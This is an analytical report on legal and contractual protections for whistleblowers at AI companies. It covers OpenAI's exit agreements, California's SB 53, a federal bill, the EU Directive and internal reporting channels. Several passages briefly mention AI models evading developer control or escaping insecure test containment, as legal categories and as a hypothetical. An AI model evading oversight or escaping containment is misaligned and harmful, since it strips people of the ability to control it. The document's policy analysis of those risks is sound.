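Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, and in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety". In a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, he put the equity at stake at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. A profile in Time gives approximately $2 million. He risked that equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because he remained under the confidentiality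 obligations he had accepted on joining.

Vox exposed the agreements on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Vox published leaked documents that made it hard to accept that he had not known. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threats. Altman had also signed the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and these allowed the company to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion".

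OpenAI then promised never to cancel vested equity, even for people who had refused to sign. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

OpenAI had never clawed back any equity, but the threat may still have worked. As in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of intimidation, a company does not need to carry out a threat that people obey. Secrecy also protected the agreements, because former staff could not easily warn the next person to leave. The provision lasted about five years, and OpenAI abandoned it within a week of the first news story, without an order from a regulator. The change depended on someone willing to lose a large amount of money, people willing to leak documents and a reporter who could explain what the documents meant.

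### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

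1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

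All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign openly. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

The campaign came with few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times story, that Microsoft had tested a new model without proper approval, which Microsoft disputed at the time. Platformer noted that this may have been because the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders could not tell whether the staff had little to reveal or were not free to speak. The uncertainty created by broad confidentiality hurts the companies too, because a lack of complaints is much better evidence of safety when employees are free to make them.

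### What the law already forbade

The next challenge relied on an existing rule. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that representatives of one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the head of the SEC, in a letter of 1 July 2024, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The representatives, who had already filed a formal complaint, alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards.

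The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, bars anyone from acting to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible breach of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to any "person", so it also covers unlisted companies.

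The SEC has punished companies for the wording of their contracts. The first such case, in 2015, was against the engineering contractor KBR, which paid a penalty even though it agreed to fix the language. In later cases employers amended their agreements and still paid significant civil penalties, according to the law firm Hinshaw. OpenAI's reversal in May therefore did not rule out a penalty for its earlier contracts, though a penalty might have had little effect on the company. The bank J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in a case under the rule in January 2024, which is about 0.02% of OpenAI's value at the time, roughly $80 billion.

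Senator Charles Grassley (2024) followed up on 1 August by asking Altman for the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations since 2023, and a list of every request from an employee to disclose information to federal authorities, with OpenAI's answer to each. Even a request that OpenAI had granted could be a sign of an unlawful restriction, because an employee should not need permission to report a securities violation to the SEC.

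The whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. This federal law lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, but it gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

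Neither law clearly protected a warning about a danger that was not illegal, as four possible disclosures show.

| Disclosure | Does Rule 21F-17 protect it? | Does trade-secret immunity protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling SEC staff in confidence that the company misled investors about safety tests | Yes | Yes |
| Telling a state official in confidence about a suspected breach of a safety law | No | Yes |
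| Telling a government AI agency in confidence about a dangerous but legal test | No | No |
| Telling a journalist about any of these | No | No |

A lawyer might avoid part of the problem by presenting a safety failure as a fraud on investors. That could work if the company had told investors that its testing was thorough and had then skipped it. It would not help an engineer whose company had kept every promise but was still about to do something reckless. The immunity also covers only claims under trade-secret law, so a company could still argue that the employee broke a separate promise not to criticise it.

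### How much secrecy a company needs

Companies have good reasons for some confidentiality. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, gets the model without paying to train it. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break into a data centre. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that didn't ask its staff for confidentiality could lose the right to sue someone who stole its secrets.

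That right matters a lot in this industry. Lawyers say AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits against rivals and former employees because other intellectual property law protects AI poorly, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI has a fair complaint, but a ban on criticism would not have helped, since a person can hand files to a competitor without criticising anyone.

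The security argument therefore supports confidentiality agreements but gives almost no support to non-disparagement clauses. Companies may still want these clauses to protect their reputation or end a quarrel. Such a clause is easier to defend when both sides have bargained over it and the employee receives something new in return, whereas OpenAI was offering people shares they already owned.

A confidentiality agreement could protect sensitive technical details without stopping staff from disclosing a danger. Suppose an engineer learns that a model failed a biological weapons test and that the company plans to release it anyway. The engineer also knows which prompts got past the safeguards, which could help an attacker, and how the company trained the model, which could help a rival. The public needs to know about the failed test and the planned release. An agreement that covered only the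 prompts and the training method would keep nearly all of the security benefit. The company would lose some control over the timing of its launch, which has commercial value, but that loss is small compared with a serious danger.

The same approach works for contracts in general. An agreement could require staff to keep secret the company's weights, code, unpublished methods, customers' data and details that would help someone attack a system or build a weapon. It could leave them free to criticise the company, describe the contract and reveal whether the company had kept its public safety promises. It could also exempt confidential reports to public authorities, even when nobody has broken a law.

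Even under a narrow agreement, the protected details may be the evidence a report needs. If the engineer reports the failed test without the prompts, the company can deny it and outsiders cannot check. Someone trustworthy has to be able to see the full evidence in private. Hilton and colleagues accepted this in their letter, agreeing that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, should use it first.

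Their fourth principle is harder for a company to accept, because it does not settle who decides that the other processes have failed. An employee who makes that decision could misjudge and expose a real secret, while a company that makes it can keep a concern under review until the model is already in use. A fixed deadline for a reply, with an outside body to judge disputes, would be a reasonable compromise, but both sides would have to trust that body.

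### Exit terms in 2026

OpenAI's promises in May 2024 addressed the threat to cancel shares more firmly than the threat to block their sale. On sales, the company told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Rewriting the exit papers also does not remove powers that a company holds under other documents, so the people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 would still need to know whether the clause on dismissed employees' shares still exists.

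Some Google DeepMind employees in London have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post investigation. Google says that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Staff want it to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. Dozens joined a discussion group about the issue, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, and one said that even an unenforceable clause serves "to basically intimidate people".

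The staff have the better argument. An assurance from current managers lowers the chance of retaliation but does not bind their successors, and a cautious person may stay silent over even a small risk of a legal fight with one of the world's richest companies. If Google never intends to enforce the clause, it loses nothing by releasing people from it. OpenAI released its former employees by sending them a memo, so Google may be able to avoid the work of rewriting many individual contracts.

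The DeepMind clause also shows why it is not enough to check exit papers. Many of the London staff had to accept the restriction to be hired, so a company could truthfully say that it asks departing employees to sign nothing while the contracts they signed when hired still bind them.

Extending any of this to Anthropic, Meta or xAI would be a guess. Coxon's public criticism suggests that Anthropic had not silenced him, but it does not show what his colleagues signed. To compare the companies, an outsider would need each one's hiring contract, share plan, exit agreement and arbitration terms. Companies could publish the blank forms without revealing technical secrets.

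## What the law protects, and whom

An employee whose contract leaves them free to speak can still lose their job for speaking. Whether the law then helps depends on how it settles six matters:

1. The people it covers, who may be a few employees or may include contractors, former staff and job applicants.
2. The subjects it covers, which may be limited to illegal conduct or may include dangers that are legal.
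3. How sure the person has to be. Most modern laws require only a reasonable belief, which protects an honest, well-grounded report even if it proves mistaken.
4. The recipients to whom the person may report.
5. Who has to prove what after the employer punishes someone.
6. What a person who wins receives.

A narrow rule on any one of these can undo generous rules on the rest. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal, partly because officials read the law's coverage narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. These low success rates may help explain why Dyck and his co-authors found no sign that the law brought more employees forward.

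### Three regimes compared

Three legal texts matter most for AI companies. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is in force and contains a chapter on whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019 and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | US bill (S. 1792) | EU Directive |
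|---|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, and people who help them report |
| Subjects | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act, that have happened or are very likely to |
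| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act | Internal channels, public authorities and, under conditions, the public |
| Proof | Employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Same as California | Employee shows a report and a harm; the court presumes a link unless the employer justifies its action |
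| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| Ban on compulsory arbitration | No | Yes | Yes |

The three are close on belief and fairly close on proof. They differ most on people, subjects and recipients.

### California's narrow group and high threshold

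SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At such a company, a member of the safety-testing team is clearly a covered employee, but an engineer who maintains the servers that run the tests may not be. A contractor hired to attack the company's models is not covered, because the definition includes only employees.

The definition leaves out many people who might come across a safety problem in their ordinary work. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects them, but only when they report lawbreaking. It would cover a salesperson who reported that the company had lied about following its safety framework, but not one who warned about a danger that broke no law.

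Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2030. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Dropping the audit requirement also affects whistleblowers, because routine audits can help hide the source of a report.

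Supporters of the law presented its narrowness as a strength. Another California State Assembly analysis described it as very light-touch and "much narrower than its predecessor", the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. In a California Legislature analysis, the bill's author stressed that it applied only to well-resourced frontier companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Newsom might also have vetoed a broader bill.

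These are good reasons to exempt a small start-up, but they don't explain why a safety tester should have more protection than an engineer at the same large company. The best argument for limiting protection by job is that people without the right expertise may misread a test and overwhelm the attorney general with mistaken reports. But the law already requires reasonable cause, and an engineer with no grounds for a claim would not meet that standard, whatever their job title.

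The threshold for danger is high as well. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
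- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition concerns a risk, so an employee does not have to wait for deaths to occur before reporting. They need a plausible account of how the harm could reach that scale in one event. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed several hundred people one at a time, no single incident would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

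The whistleblower chapter's list of recipients oddly omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 has that office receive incident reports from companies and the public. An employee who warned that office, instead of the attorney general, about a danger that breaks no law might lose the chapter's protection. Employees can avoid the problem by going to the attorney general, who can forward reports to other state agencies, but those without a lawyer may not know to do this.

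SB 53 offers faster relief. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation, and the judge must consider how the employer's conduct might frighten other staff. The order stays in force while the company appeals.

The law's financial provisions are weaker. Its civil penalty applies to companies that make misleading statements, break their own frameworks, or fail to publish documents or report incidents, but not to companies that retaliate against whistleblowers. The chapter on whistleblowers provides for legal fees but sets no sum for lost pay or shares, so employees must seek damages under California's other laws. Retaliation therefore remains fairly cheap for a company with billions in revenue.

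Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often staff use these protections. The attorney general must publish anonymised, aggregated information about their reports every year from 1 January 2027.

### The federal bill

Six senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill has no computing threshold and would cover anyone a business pays for work, so a contractor at a small start-up would have the same rights as a researcher at OpenAI.

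The bill's central phrase, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard is decades old and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations (New York is the one exception they name), so the bill would fill a gap for private-sector staff who report dangers that break no law.

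The bill protects reports about a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, or about conduct the person reasonably believes to be such a failure. An engineer who reports a danger on the day they discover it may do so before the company has had time to respond. A sensible court would probably still protect that engineer, since the bill aims to encourage early warnings, but a company's lawyer could argue otherwise. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

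A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could take the case to a federal court and request a jury trial. They might therefore wait six months, a long time in the AI industry, before the court case began.

Double back pay is worth less to an AI engineer than it sounds. The bill does not define back pay. If it includes equity, a year without work would bring the median Anthropic engineer about $1.1 million, twice their annual pay. If it covers only cash wages, they would get between $480,000 and $620,000, though the bill's provision for compensatory damages might make up some of the difference. Courts also usually subtract what the person has earned elsewhere, so an engineer hired by a competitor after a month might get only one month's pay, doubled, while losing years of unvested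 shares.

The ban on compulsory arbitration is more valuable. No contract could waive the rights the bill grants or force a whistleblower into private proceedings first. The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, so California would struggle to copy this provision, and it probably has to come from Congress.

### The defence bill and the House proposals

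In June 2026 Senators Charles Grassley and Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their proposal as amendment 6115, one of more than 230 that senators submitted that day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", meaning a senator could call it up later but nobody had yet debated it.

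The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 already covered current and former independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors. The amendment's advantage was a better chance of getting a vote.

The Senate moved slowly, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill that the full House had passed with a Senate committee's version. A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. It includes a water-projects act and a forestry act, so provisions did not have to concern defence to be included. It is unconfirmed whether this text contains the whistleblower amendment. Even if it does, the amendment would protect nobody until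 both chambers had passed the bill and the president had signed it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a separate House proposal, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override, for three years, state laws regulating the development of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their whistleblower standards, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them.

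Federal protection would help staff in states that have none. Staff in California could lose protection if the federal rules were weaker than SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. The draft uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion for the catastrophic risks that companies must address in their safety frameworks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the present minimum into "a federal ceiling". Sayidali and colleagues welcomed the draft's whistleblower provisions only "to an extent" and prefer Grassley's bill.

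Parts of the draft returned in July as the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill that proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Such rules could help whistleblowers even without mentioning them. If the law required secure containment, an engineer who reported an insecure test environment would be reporting a violation, and many existing whistleblower laws protect such reports.

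### Europe's three routes

The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a person report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. The authority normally has to acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The person can then go public and keep their protection if neither the company nor the authority has taken appropriate action in time.

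They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe that a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can do the same if reporting to the authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

The Directive covers a wide range of people, including job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment and colleagues who help someone report. But it protects only reports about breaches of EU law, so it does not cover a report about a danger that no EU rule addresses. It defines breaches fairly broadly, to include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, and it covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen.

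The AI Act closed much of this gap by creating rules that an AI company could break. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for reports of suspected breaches. People can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The Directive's protection for such reports did not begin until August 2026. For about nine months, an insider who reported a suspected breach of the Act to the AI Office had no clear protection unless the report also concerned a field that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data.

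Geography limits the Directive more than its wording does. It works through the national laws of the member states, and a dismissed employee has to go to a national court. This helps staff at Mistral in Paris or in an American company's Dublin office. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, which has real powers, but a European court is unlikely to get them their job back if they are fired. Most people who build frontier models are in a similar position and get little protection from EU law.

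### One warning under three laws

Suppose an engineer concludes that a test environment cannot contain an unreleased model. The test will begin in two weeks, and as far as the engineer knows, nobody has broken any law. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing. The engineer then tells a public agency, and finally a reporter.

| Recipient | SB 53 | US bill, if enacted | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
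| Manager | Protected if the engineer's job covers such risks and the danger could reach catastrophic scale | Probably protected | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes that a breach of the AI Act has occurred or is very likely |
| Agency | Same conditions, and it must be the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Same condition |
| Reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if a breach may pose an imminent danger, or if the agency has failed to act in time |

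Under California law, a model's escape fits one of the listed events, since the model would be evading its developer's control. The scale of the harm is harder to establish. An engineer who had correctly predicted only a break-in at another company's platform would have had weaker protection than one who predicted greater harm, because it would have been hard to argue that the break-in might injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

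But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to follow what they publish. If the company's framework commits it to secure containment, a leaky test environment may breach SB 53. The engineer would then not need to show any risk of catastrophe, and even an engineer whose job fell outside the definition could use the general whistleblower law. The framework would be worth reading before the engineer writes to the manager.

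Under the federal bill, the engineer's position improves once the manager has ignored the warning, because that is a clear failure to respond. The choice of agency also matters less, since the engineer could report to any regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to any member of Congress.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The scope of this exemption is disputed, and if it covers this test, there may be no breach to report. Even then, the Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information fell within its scope, so an engineer who made a reasonable mistake about the exemption should still be protected.

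With only two weeks left, the engineer could not wait three months for the AI Office to reply before calling a reporter. They would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger and persuade a court afterwards that it applied.

The American texts do not protect disclosures to journalists. This is defensible, because a reporter has no duty to protect technical secrets and no power to stop a test. But if an agency ignores an engineer's warning, the engineer is protected only in going to another official. Lawmakers could protect disclosures to the press under strict conditions without protecting every leak, as Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 does. That act also covers warnings about dangers to health and safety that break no law.

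### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Even when a law covers the report, the employee has to show that the punishment was connected to it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against him.

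Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A colleague may also have made a sincere complaint that managers treated more severely because they were tired of her objections. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would want to know whether the complaint came before or after the objections, who made the decision, what they knew, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had not opposed a launch. The company holds nearly all of this evidence. It may also have a duty to protect the privacy of the person who complained, so even an innocent employer would find it hard to clear its name in public.

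A dismissal soon after an objection is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for other people. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company dismisses 5% of its senior staff each year for ordinary reasons, or about 0.6% in any six weeks. It also dismisses 2% of people who object to a launch, in retaliation, within six weeks of the objection. Retaliation would then account for 2 ÷ (2 + 0.6), or about 77%, of the dismissals within six weeks of an objection.

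But a safety executive objects as part of the job, perhaps every month, so almost any dismissal, whatever its cause, will come soon after an objection. If only 0.2% of those objections lead to retaliation, the share falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

The rules on proof in SB 53 and the federal bill reduce this difficulty. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, even if the employer also had other reasons. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee under the similar post-Enron law does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the person regardless, the company loses, although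 it would win under the ordinary civil standard.

The European presumption goes further, because the employee does not have to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. An employer that acted for good reasons then needs records to prove it, which is a burden, but a large company can prepare for it.

These rules wouldn't help someone whose report the law doesn't cover. The executive's concerns about child safety, as her supporters describe them, don't resemble the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers. California's general law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a legal violation. The federal bill might cover a substantial and specific danger to children's health, but it was not law when OpenAI dismissed her.

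A person in her position can improve their chances by putting the concern in writing before any dispute begins, stating the danger and the rule the company may be breaking. A dated record that managers cannot alter makes it much harder for the company to deny later that it knew about the warning.

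## Reporting channels inside the company

Most insiders first raise a problem inside their company. Three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had already done so, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders and presses companies to improve their reporting channels.

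AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. If the 95% and 75% figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). The groups differ, so this ratio is only a rough illustration. Part of the gap also exists because a company can't punish someone for a confidential report to the SEC that it never learns about.

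An internal channel still has advantages over an agency. The people who run it can get a test stopped the same afternoon, and they can look at secret evidence without anyone breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### What California requires of large developers

SB 53 makes an internal channel compulsory for large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, such a company has three duties:

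- It must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's rules for developers.
- It must update the person every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

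The monthly updates are the most demanding part, because a company needs a two-way messaging system to update an anonymous person. If the engineer's report arrived the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not hear of it for three months, but the test begins in two weeks.

When a report accuses an officer or director, an exception in the statute removes the company's duty to share the report with that person, but the exception does not forbid sharing it. The statute also does not specify who should investigate, how long the investigation may take, or whether the whistleblower can appeal.

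LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies another gap. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely misread a test log could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity through a leak and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

The penalties are also weak. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million do not apply to a company that has a bad reporting channel or none at all. According to LawAI, the state labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for breaking whistleblower rules, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company required to have a channel.

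### Where a report can get stuck

Suppose the engineer now turns to the company's formal channel. OpenAI's is the easiest to follow, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers most of the stages in detail.

Employees have to know that a channel exists before they can use it. Many insiders at frontier companies don't know or understand their employer's system, according to interviews described in AIWI's *AI Companies*. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would deter people with something to report. AIWI gives no sample size, so these accounts don't show how common the problem is. Publishing the policy is an easy remedy, since staff can then read it at home.

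OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets the Compliance team, which runs it, exchange messages with the reporter. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the reporter, but the contents of a report still can. Suppose an engineer reports a flaw, and 40 people can open the test logs. If Compliance asks which weekend the flaw appeared and who dismissed it in a meeting, honest answers might narrow the 40 possible reporters to two. An investigator can reduce this risk by collecting a whole month of logs and interviewing the entire team, but that takes time.

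Someone then has to classify the report. OpenAI separates misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of its AI safety policies, from "AI Safety Concerns", such as weak safeguards or gaps in testing. It assigns an investigator to credible misconduct reports, while Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns in a process that is "not considered a formal investigation".

OpenAI has a fair reason for the distinction. Staff at an AI company often disagree about safety, and they would argue less freely if every disagreement could start an investigation into a colleague. But the review covers whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so executives who knew about the leak and ran the test anyway could pass. If the engineer has evidence that someone is knowingly breaking a containment rule, the engineer should say so in the report, because a knowing violation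 is misconduct.

The label also affects feedback. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally sends an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy does not mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both anyway, but a person who doesn't know an update is due can't object if it doesn't arrive.

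The investigator has to be independent of the accused. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, but the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, which could be a problem if the accused is a senior executive. OpenAI's earlier channel ran through its legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called a major conflict of interest because the same lawyers would defend the company. OpenAI has since moved the work to its Compliance team, which helps, but AIWI still finds that team's independence from lawyers and executives ambiguous.

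As of December 2025, reports that Anthropic had broken its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder. He knows the framework well enough to judge a report quickly, but a report that the company has broken it is partly a report about his own work, even if it doesn't name him. Only reports about his own behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead.

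A report that gets this far may still not reach the board. At OpenAI, Compliance can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's safety committee. The engineer who raised the concern can't require Compliance to do so, and the policy offers no appeal.

Someone has to keep a record of reports. Three vague complaints about one test environment over six months may add up to a serious warning, but only if someone files them together. The record also matters if the company later dismisses an engineer who made a report. According to AIWI, OpenAI gives no assurance that it won't claim legal privilege over discussions of a report. The engineer's lawyer might therefore never see those discussions.

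### What the companies have published

On 30 July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called "Publish Your Policies". OpenAI was then the only frontier company with a public whistleblowing policy, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its partial policy that December, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026.

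The table compares five companies using their own documents where these exist, and otherwise their answers to the survey in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rated each policy on 29 points using evidence up to 3 June.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
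|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's general code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy | None |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside platform | Yes, by its own account | No evidence of two-way anonymous messages | Yes, by its own account, without specified technical safeguards |
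| Who handles reports | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board or audit committee, compliance or legal department, and HR, by its own account | Outside service takes reports | Compliance or legal department |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct | None found | 7, 30 and 90 days, by its own account | None found | None |
| Route for complaints about executives | Possible referral to a board committee | President, if the complaint is about the officer | Separate channel, according to the index | None found | Says it can investigate senior management |
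| Score out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Only xAI has published nothing. It told the institute that its private policy explicitly covers violations of law but not other safety concerns, so the policy would not cover a dangerous but legal test. Google and Meta have published general documents but no full whistleblowing policy, and neither answered when Transformer asked whether it would publish one.

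Some of the institute's scores are questionable. It gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Correcting this one item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6, so the order of the top three means little. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2025 that it acknowledges reports within seven days, yet the 2026 index gives it zero on that item. Google DeepMind has no public policy, so outsiders can't tell which is right.

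A company can also score decently and still treat its critics harshly. Meta got an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's staff will probably pay more attention to her case than to any policy.

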